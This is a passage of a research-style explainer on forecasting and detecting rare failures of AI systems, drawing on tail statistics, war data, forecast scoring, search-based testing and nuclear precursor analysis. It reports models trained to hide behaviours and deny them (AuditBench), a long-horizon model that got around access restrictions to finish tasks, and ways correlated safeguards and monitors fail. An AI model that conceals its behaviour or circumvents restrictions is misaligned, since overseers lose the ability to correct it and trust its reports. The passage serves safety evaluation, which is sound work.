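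Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used such plots on 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They chose a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts and gave a shape of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. With a tenth as many conflicts, the standard error would be about three times as large, and it would be hard to tell whether the shape was above 1. Several thresholds are usually plausible after these checks, so an evaluator should report how much the forecast changes across them.

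### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models. They wanted to use a test of 1,000 prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt among, say, 100,000 would be. Counting failures doesn't help if the test had none, so they measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. This can be one in a million for a prompt that never produced a harmful answer in the test. Where measuring it requires repeated answers, the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could reduce the computation needed.

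They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, while a probability can't pass 1. A line fitted to the scores can therefore be extended indefinitely without forecasting an impossible probability. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores

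$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

and finds $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. This amounts to assuming that the scores have a shape of zero. Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy. A language model's training loss improves predictably as developers spend more computation, and picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. That is a reason to try the line, but not a proof that it will hold.

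Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts reaches a probability of one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds.

| Prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
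| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A straight line in $\log p$ would instead have reached 100% at the top 1 in 100,000 and gone past it after that.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1 in 1,000 prompts had reached 0.1%, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would be 18%. If they had reached only 0.001%, the forecast would be 0.03%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a single prompt determines that measurement. Fitting ten points reduces the problem, but the ten highest scores still depend heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

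### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the probability that several Claude models would answer each prompt with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This measurement takes a single run of the model per prompt. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

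As a comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to assuming that $-\log p$ is log-normal. The comparison directly tests whether ignoring most of the data helps.

| | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt, in factors of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
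| Gain from a test of 1,000 prompts instead of 100, in factors of ten | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error in plain probability was under two percentage points, so many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter.

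Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose probability would pass a set level, such as 50%, when few or no test prompts had passed it. The line was off by a factor of about six on average. The log-normal fit was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test prompts and about 11,000 with 1,000. More data made it worse because nearly all the extra prompts were ordinary, so the curve fit ordinary prompts more closely rather than the extreme ones the forecast depended on.

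Another forecast was of the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful, which can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. The line's error was a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal fit.

Checking for one particular sentence is a narrow test, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 3 when assuming that use would be no worse than the test. Errors were also small when they forecast which system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. But a model's choice between two written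 options may be weak evidence of what it does when it acts freely.

All these results come from tests and "deployments" drawn at random from the same set of prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Their deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts because that is only slightly further on a logarithmic chart, but each added factor of ten brings in kinds of prompt that were too rare to affect the fitted line. Wang's attempt to predict severe errors on hard questions from a line fitted to easy ones failed in a similar way because conditions changed between the two.

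### Why the line usually overshoots, and when it doesn't

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out what the error of this method consists of. For the worst case in use,

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = \text{rank term} + \text{curvature term} - \text{missed-mode term} + \text{remainder}$$

The rank term comes from chance. Even if the true tail is straight, the ten highest scores scatter around it, and fitting a line to them gives too steep a slope on average. The forecast is then too high for almost any test size an evaluator would choose. In the worked example, where the true value at the top 1 in 100,000 is 1.7%, the average score forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts would correspond to about 6%. This fits Jones and colleagues' results, in which only 34% of forecasts were too low, when an unbiased method would be too low half the time.

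The curvature term appears when the tail bends. If the tail shrinks faster than an exponential, the forecast overshoots more, and if it shrinks more slowly, the two errors partly cancel. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores for real conversations from WildChat, including answer length and toxicity. The scores' tails had very different shapes, and some ended abruptly because the score had a maximum, so no single correction would have suited them all.

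For safety, overprediction is the better error to make. A missed mode can reverse it. If the mode makes up a share $\epsilon$ of cases, the chance that it is absent from a test of $m$ cases but present among $N$ uses is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right] \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

A type of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses will be absent from a 1,000-case test about 90% of the time, but will appear about ten times in 100,000 uses. If each of those prompts produces a failure half the time, the deployment will have about five failures from them alone, and its worst prompt will have an elicitation probability of 50%, not the 1.7% or 6% extrapolated from the line. The ten highest scores in the test all came from ordinary prompts, so the line correctly describes how ordinary prompts get worse, but not how this rare type behaves.

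A generalised Pareto fit with a free shape can follow a tail that bends, but it doesn't help here because the ordinary prompts contain no trace of the mode. Adjusting the forecast by the average error of past forecasts also fails, because two tests with nearly identical results can precede deployments with very different missed modes. A larger test does help. The mode is absent from 37% of tests with 10,000 cases and from about 5% of tests with 30,000, which is the zero-failure bound again. When a test includes only one or two cases of the mode, the fitted line can swing sharply from one test to the next.

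### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a pool of tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, fit the line to the test set, and compare its forecasts with the worst results in the deployment set. They then train the model to reduce the squared difference. They draw a new split at every step because, with a fixed split, the model learned to do worse on the specific tasks in the test set.

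On its own, this objective is flawed because a model that fails everywhere is easy to predict. In early trials, models became more predictable by getting riskier, so the researchers blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task. If a dangerous prompt scores above the line, the main way left to close the gap is to make the model safer on that prompt.

They tested this in two small settings. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 nearly always contained at least one. In the second, a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps.

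In the password game, the new training method reduced the typical error in forecasting the worst leak probability from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of about 2. Ordinary training against leaks made the model equally safe but improved the forecasts much less and changed the model's other behaviour far more. On the grid, the two kinds of training improved the forecasts about equally, but the new method did better after a simple correction for average error. With a larger model of 8 billion parameters, the password results were much weaker, with the typical error falling from a factor of about 12 to about 9 in only three runs.

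The training pools included examples of the rare mode, both the optimised attacks and the trap layouts, so the held-out passwords and grids were new cases of kinds of danger already in the pools. The experiments therefore support using the method for a danger that developers know about and expect small tests to miss. They give no evidence that it would help with a danger nobody has thought of.

### The average death toll of a war

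Researchers who study war have a longer-running dispute over how far to trust a record of extremes. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history, and that deaths in war have fallen as a share of the world's population. Part of his case is the "long peace", the decades since 1945 without a war between major powers.

Cirillo and Taleb object that averages from the record can't support such a claim. When they adjusted death tolls to the world population of 2015, the shape was about 1.6, which implies an infinite mean. That is impossible, because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore set an upper limit $H$ of 7.2 billion deaths and a lower threshold $L$, and transformed each death toll $Y$:

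$$Z = L - H\log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

$Z$ is almost the same as $Y$ for all but the largest tolls. As $Y$ approaches the whole population, $Z$ goes to infinity, so the standard formula can apply to $Z$. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to $Z$, converted it back to a distribution for $Y$, and calculated the mean of $Y$, which they call the "shadow mean".

For conflicts above 145,000 adjusted deaths, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average, and a chapter in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true mean at at least three times the recorded one. The recorded average tends to be too low because most records of a heavy-tailed process don't include the rare events that account for much of its mean.

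The shadow mean is itself mostly extrapolation. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, but under Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share. Its size therefore depends on the fitted curve holding for wars worse than any in the data. Relying on the recorded average instead means assuming that no such war will happen, which is harder to defend.

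Historical death tolls are often little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb tested how much this affected their results by refitting 100,000 resampled versions of the data, and the shape parameter fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of them. But resampling can't correct for changes in the world. The record combines Roman revolts with the Second World War, and it contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. We can't estimate the frequency or death toll of such a war from a curve fitted to earlier wars.

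### Whether the long peace could be luck

Judging whether the risk of a large war has changed also requires a long record. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of 60 years without one is $e^{-60/93}$, or about 52%, so a gap that long is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The gap would have to last about 280 years before its probability fell to 5%.

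Adjusting for population makes ancient wars much larger, so conflicts above the same threshold come every 35 years on average and a 60-year gap has a probability of 18%. Even on these adjusted figures, a gap of that length wouldn't be strong evidence of change. Pinker prefers them because they reflect the risk to one person. Critics reply that a fall in the share of people killed isn't much comfort if the number killed stays the same. No statistical test will settle this disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

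According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), researchers have reached opposite conclusions about trends in war depending on which conflicts they include, which variable they analyse and what they count as a change. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset used data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the "long peace", the relative quiet since 1945, reflects a change in the underlying risk of war. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he simulated histories in which that risk never changes, and found that periods as quiet as the long peace, or as violent as the period before it, were not unusual. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

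Pinker replied to Taleb that his book describes a decline that has already happened and doesn't promise that it will continue. Cirillo and Taleb accept that wars were probably fewer and smaller in the 50 years after 1945. To that extent the two sides are addressing different questions, since Pinker describes what happened while Cirillo and Taleb estimate the risk that produced it.

A test that fails to find a change also doesn't show that there was none. If the rate of these large wars had halved after 1945, the chance of 60 quiet years would be 72% instead of 52%, so the observation barely favours either possibility. Cirillo and Taleb concede in one passage that present data are neither for nor against a structural change, although their summary presents the results as contradicting the long peace. Judging whether the risk has fallen requires other evidence, for instance about nuclear deterrence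 or trade.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even after the outcomes are known. The most common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for each case | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 |
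| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 0.000999 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.001000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001080 |

Compared with the correct forecast, a wrong one adds an average penalty equal to the square of its error in probability. For an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 adds only one in a million. If the event is a wiped database that does a million units of harm, that forecast misses an expected loss of 1,000 units per case. The added penalty for forecasting 1 in 100 is 81 times as large, so a cautious forecaster looks worse than one who denies the risk. In a run of 1,000 cases, there is also a 37% chance that the event never happens, and then the forecast of 0 gets a perfect score and beats the correct one.

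The logarithmic score distinguishes between small probabilities much better. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the same example, the correct forecast has an average penalty of 0.0079, and a forecast of one in a million has an average penalty of 0.0138. A forecast of 0 gets an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs, which led Parulekar and Liu to design a finite penalty. But nearly all of the difference still comes from the one case in 1,000 where the event happens, so even a score that makes good use of those few events still needs them to be in the data.

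### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Ordinary cases provide little evidence about extreme ones, and the public often judges forecasts by the extreme cases alone. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the city. Higher courts later acquitted them.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring forecasts only when the extreme event happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose two analysts estimate each month the chance that a database will be wiped. One always says 1%, the other always says 90%, and a wipe happens once in 100 months. Scored on that month alone, the  second analyst looks far better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.98 (lower is better). Over all 100 months, the first analyst does better, averaging 0.01 against 0.80.

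The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes that were partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
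| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The highest outcomes are high partly because of luck, which an honest forecaster could not have predicted. A forecaster who always exaggerates happens to make up for that luck. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but rare severe events are seldom that predictable.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its demand forecast only on days when the strawberries sell out. The shop will find that the forecast was too low on those days, even if it is right on average. Raising all the forecasts in response would leave the shop with rotting fruit on the other days.

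Giving extreme outcomes more weight in the average doesn't solve the problem. Lerch and colleagues explain that if the weight depends on what happened, forecasters get the best expected score by inflating the probability of whatever carries the most weight. A sound alternative puts the weight on the question instead of the outcome. For a forecast that gives probability $F(z)$ to an outcome of at most $z$, one such score is

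$$\int_r^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above $r$. It ignores how well someone predicts ordinary outcomes, but it still charges a forecaster who predicted an extreme one on a day when nothing happened. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

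The score easily identifies the extremist forecast but hardly separates the perfect forecast from the uninformed one. Lerch and colleagues also found in their first simulations that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting which of two forecasts was right. Weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate but adds no information about the tail.

Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the dilemma. If a method forecasts a rate of 1 in 1,000 for many different behaviours, about 1 in 1,000 of those cases should fail, and 3,000 cases without a failure would suggest that the forecasts are too high. For a single rare behaviour, the practical check is to use 1,000 prompts to forecast the results of 100,000, then run the 100,000, as Jones and colleagues did. An accurate forecast at that scale is good evidence that the method will work for ten times as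 many prompts, but much weaker evidence that it will work for a billion uses, where a failure mode with a rate of 1 in 10 million would appear about 100 times.

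## Searching for severe failures and measuring the steps that lead to them

A severe failure can be too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size, and too different from ordinary failures to be predicted from their trend. An evaluator can then search for inputs that cause it, or measure the more common steps that must happen first. If neither method is conclusive, the developer can release the system to a few users and watch what it does.

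### Search compared with random testing

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration that search finds failures that random testing misses. They tested two kinds of agent trained by trial and error in a simulator. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, or runs. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

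The finished agents failed too rarely for a program to learn from their records which starting conditions were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the program on records of earlier versions of each agent, which had failed much more often. Their search drew a random batch of starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

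| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Typical saving when finding one failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Saving when estimating the failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 14 times | 34 times |

(The first three rows are medians over five agents, so the savings don't exactly match the episode counts.)

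The savings are much smaller in the last row because, to estimate a failure rate, the evaluator has to sample every kind of dangerous starting condition and reweight the results. A search for a failure succeeds as soon as it reaches one such condition.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

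Later work applies the same idea to language models. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts, using a search that learned from each round of graded answers. It found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning did. This gain is much smaller than the 3,100-fold gain because these failures were common. The search's planning component alone raised the failure rate by 4.2 percentage points. When several in a hundred random questions already produce failures, no search can find failures thousands of times faster.

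### What a failure found by search proves

One failure proves that the system can fail in that way. It doesn't give a rate, because the search chose the case for being dangerous. But if the evaluator can estimate how often such a case arises in use, the failure does set a lower limit on the overall rate $F$:

$$F \ge u(x)\,f(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the case's share of use and $f(x)$ is its probability of failure. Suppose a search finds a kind of request that makes the customer-service agent wipe the database half the time, and such requests make up one task in 10 million. The agent's wipe rate is then at least one in 20 million. That is five times the company's limit, so the company can reject the agent without knowing about its other failures.

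The share of tests that fail during a search depends on the search as well as the system being tested. *CART* (2026) describes a search that adapts fixed benchmark cases to a model's answers, which usually produced higher failure rates than replaying the same cases unchanged. In one comparison, the search ran fewer tests in the category with the highest failure rate, so a different search could have produced a different overall rate for the same model.

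A stress test is narrower than a search because it imposes one harsh condition the evaluator chose. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave AI agents a simulated internet in which one article among thousands was false, and reports that this was enough to make them fail. People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The human comparison matters because a stress test can make a task impossible, in which case failure wouldn't reveal a weakness in the agent. The result doesn't show how often agents in real use encounter a false article that they would believe.

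### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is evidence of safety only in proportion to its power, which is the chance that it would have found a failure if there had been one. Let $q$ be the evaluator's probability, before the search, that the system has a certain kind of severe failure, and let $d$ be the search's power to find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

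$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a severe failure exists, then searches for one and finds nothing. The probability falls to 9% if the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing failure, but only to 44% if it had a 20% chance.

Evaluators can estimate a search's power by planting failures and counting how many it finds, much as they can test a grader by mixing known failures into the answers it grades. If the search finds all 20 planted failures, its power for failures like those is probably at least 86%. If it finds 15, its power could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

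Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind on language models, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Another language model, the "investigator", then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

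| Search | Share of runs that found the behaviour | Remaining probability of a hidden behaviour after a clean search, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tools, hardest training method | 22.2% | 44% |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 39% |
| Average over tools, easiest training method | 51.3% | 33% |
| Best tool, easiest training method | 86.6% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the formula and assumes that someone can check each guess and throw out the wrong ones. The same investigator could therefore provide fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the model acquired its behaviour. In a real audit, nobody knows which row applies. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a single training method could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

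Detection power also varied between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Giving it records of an automated audit lowered the first count to 37 and raised the second to 41. Each tool had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 kinds of behaviour, a small sample of what a model might hide.

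Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this narrow training leaves traces that might be absent when a behaviour develops from more diffuse training. A search can also look weaker than it is if the model never learned the planted failure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. The check used smaller models than the ones in the table, so it doesn't overturn those figures, but evaluators should run a similar check before counting a miss against the search.

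*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic also tested its auditing agents on planted flaws, and that it uses the agents to help audit models such as Claude 4. Testing them this way first is sensible, but when they find nothing wrong with a real model, their detection rate is known only for flaws like the planted ones.

This kind of search might be unable to find some failures, such as one triggered only by a secret password. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and thinks examining the model's internals is more promising. In AuditBench, tools that examined internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted the model. But a tester could bring out the behaviours in AuditBench by finding the right topic, so the comparison doesn't settle what would work on Hilton's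 example.

A search can also have low power because the system never gets a chance to fail. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has models take over coding sessions that another model began. This makes the test more realistic, but in some runs the agent never had an opportunity to misbehave. If only 200 of 1,000 clean runs offered one, the zero-failure bound on misbehaviour per opportunity is 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

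### Multiplying the steps to an accident

Most organisations have safeguards between a mistake and a disaster. An evaluator can use these safeguards to estimate the rate of disasters that are too rare to observe. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

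Suppose the customer-service agent wrongly tries to delete the database in one task in 1,000. A permission check misses one such attempt in 100. A second program then reviews the command before it runs, and also misses one in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, the wipe rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The company would need to run about 100 million tasks to see ten wipes. It can reach about the same precision with 200,000 trials by measuring the steps separately. The agent will attempt about 100 deletions in 100,000 ordinary tasks, which gives the rate of deletion attempts. The company can then stage 100,000 deletion attempts on a copy of the system. About 1,000 will get past the permission check, and about ten of those will also get past the reviewer. The staged attempts have to resemble real ones, or the safeguards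 may catch them more easily than they would catch real ones.

This approach needs less testing because it multiplies conditional probabilities, as multilevel splitting does. But the stages here are real safeguards that the company can test, so the evaluator doesn't need a score for how close a case is to failing.

### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of one in 10 million depends heavily on independence. Suppose both safeguards use the same software to read commands, and an unusually formatted command defeats both. If this shared cause accounts for 10% of the permission check's misses, the reviewer misses all of those and its usual 1% of the rest:

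$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

The wipe rate rises about elevenfold, to 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.109, or about 1.1 in a million. At a million tasks a year, the company would lose its database about once a year instead of once a decade.

| Share of the first safeguard's misses with a cause that also defeats the second | Wipes per million tasks | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 time |
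| 1% | 0.2 | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 times |
| 50% | 5.1 | 51 times |
| 100% | 10 | 100 times |

Testing each safeguard on its own would hardly reveal the problem, because in the 10% case the reviewer's overall miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. To detect it, the evaluator has to test the reviewer on attempts that got past the permission check. Out of 300 such attempts, this reviewer would miss about 33, compared with about three for an independent reviewer.

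Improving the reviewer wouldn't help much either. Even if it caught every attempt without a shared cause, the rate would fall only from 1.09 to 1 in a million. The company would do better to have the reviewer read commands with different software. Separately written programs can still make the same mistakes, but the company can repeat the test on 300 attempts to see whether the change worked.

Yu and colleagues point out that probability estimates in safety engineering include dependencies among failure modes, whereas AI safety benchmarks typically report a single failure rate without a confidence interval. Leaving out dependencies is a serious problem when the safeguards around a language model are also language models, especially copies of the same one, because they may miss the same problems it does.

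### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied this reasoning to real incidents for decades. In 1978, a review group recommended that the agency use operating records more to assess risk. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants.

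Workplace safety managers choose precursors by asking how bad an incident could have been, while the NRC calculates a probability. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened, then calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but no accident started, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

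One significant precursor occurred at the Catawba plant in 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. The emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to close it. Nothing melted, but the NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000, so 500 events like this one would produce one case of core damage on average.

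Analysts also look for safeguards that were out of service at the same time for unrelated reasons. For example, if a generator fails its monthly test, they may find that it couldn't have worked at any time since its last successful test. If staff had taken the other generator out of service for five days during that month, the plant had no working generator during those days. An analyst who examined the two outages separately would miss the most dangerous period. Analysts can still miss overlaps, because plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single unit in a system that has several.

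Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Initial screening eliminated 141, and nine of the other 24 proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had filed no event report. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, two of which carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A count of precursors is therefore dominated by common cases too, which is why the NRC also adds up their probabilities.

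The NRC takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that its oversight works. The evidence for this is weak, since two events dominate the total and one more like them would change it a lot. The report also notes that faults in emergency generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the highest three-year count in the programme's history. Some of those are not separate events, since a single generator fault at the Susquehanna plant counted as a precursor at both of its reactors.

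A plant model can miss a hazard, just as a test can miss a kind of case. Most of the NRC's models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must judge those risks separately. The programme's definition also limits what it covers, because analysts discard candidates that couldn't have led to core damage, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains.

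The customer-service company could run a similar programme. In a million tasks, the agent makes about 1,000 deletion attempts, and about ten get past the permission check. If the safeguards are independent, each of those ten has a 1% chance of ending in a wipe, which gives 0.1 expected wipes a year. With the shared cause, each has a 10.9% chance, which gives 1.1 expected wipes a year. The company can learn about its wipe rate even in a year with no wipes, as long as it records which safeguard stopped each attempt.

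### Releasing a system in stages

An event tree contains only the steps that someone thought to include, and real use may involve others. Developers can look for these missing steps by giving a new system to a small group first, monitoring it, and expanding access only if nothing serious happens.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures found through monitored internal use. The company had let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, and in some sessions the model got around restrictions on its access to finish its task. OpenAI's existing evaluations, designed for models that do shorter tasks, had not detected this behavior. The company paused access to the model.

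Short tests can miss such failures simply because they have few steps. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, about 0.01% of ten-step tasks will contain a mistake, compared with about 5% of 5,000-step tasks. Long sessions also create situations that short ones don't. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

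OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the outcome isn't. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

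This is good evidence that limited release can reveal what evaluations miss, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI gives no number of replays or sessions from which to calculate a bound. Tests built from incidents also cover only similar failures. Uesato and colleagues similarly reran their humanoid agents from every starting position that had caused a fall in training. One agent no longer fell from any of these positions but still fell from others.

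The size of each stage determines how much harm it can do. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. If the next stage has 10,000 tasks, a system with that rate will fail about 30 times unless someone stops it, compared with about three times in a stage of 1,000. Monitoring for precursors makes larger stages safer, since the developer can pause after a safeguard blocks a deletion attempt instead of waiting for a wipe.

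Learning from incidents requires that the first one be survivable. A company with a good backup can lose its database, fix the cause and continue. If the first failure could kill thousands of people or put the system beyond its developer's control, there may be no later stage to apply the lesson. Staged release also gives false reassurance when harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts.

### Representative and adversarial testing

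Critics of adversarial testing argue that a determined searcher can make almost any system fail. If so, a collection of striking failures doesn't help a buyer decide which of two systems is safer, or whether either is safe enough. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports a related criticism that research on AI systems acting against people's wishes relies on anecdotes and lacks clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

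The paper addresses this with a controlled experiment that placed 23 language models in 11 artificial situations where they could do something people would disapprove of. The experiment varied 12 features of those situations independently and collected more than 600,000 samples. Conflicts between goals and explicit instructions not to do such things were among the features with the largest effects. An experiment like this measures how much a condition changes the failure rate. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator also needs to know how often the condition arises, which replaying real conversations can help establish.

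The main argument for adversarial testing is that the way a system is used changes once someone has a reason to look for failures. The system itself can also search them out. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model writes code that imitates the rules of a game, and a planning program uses the code to choose its moves. A check of 1,000 random games will usually miss an error in a rule that matters in only one game in 10,000. But the planner chooses moves that lead to the positions the code gets wrong, so an error that was rare in testing can become common in play.

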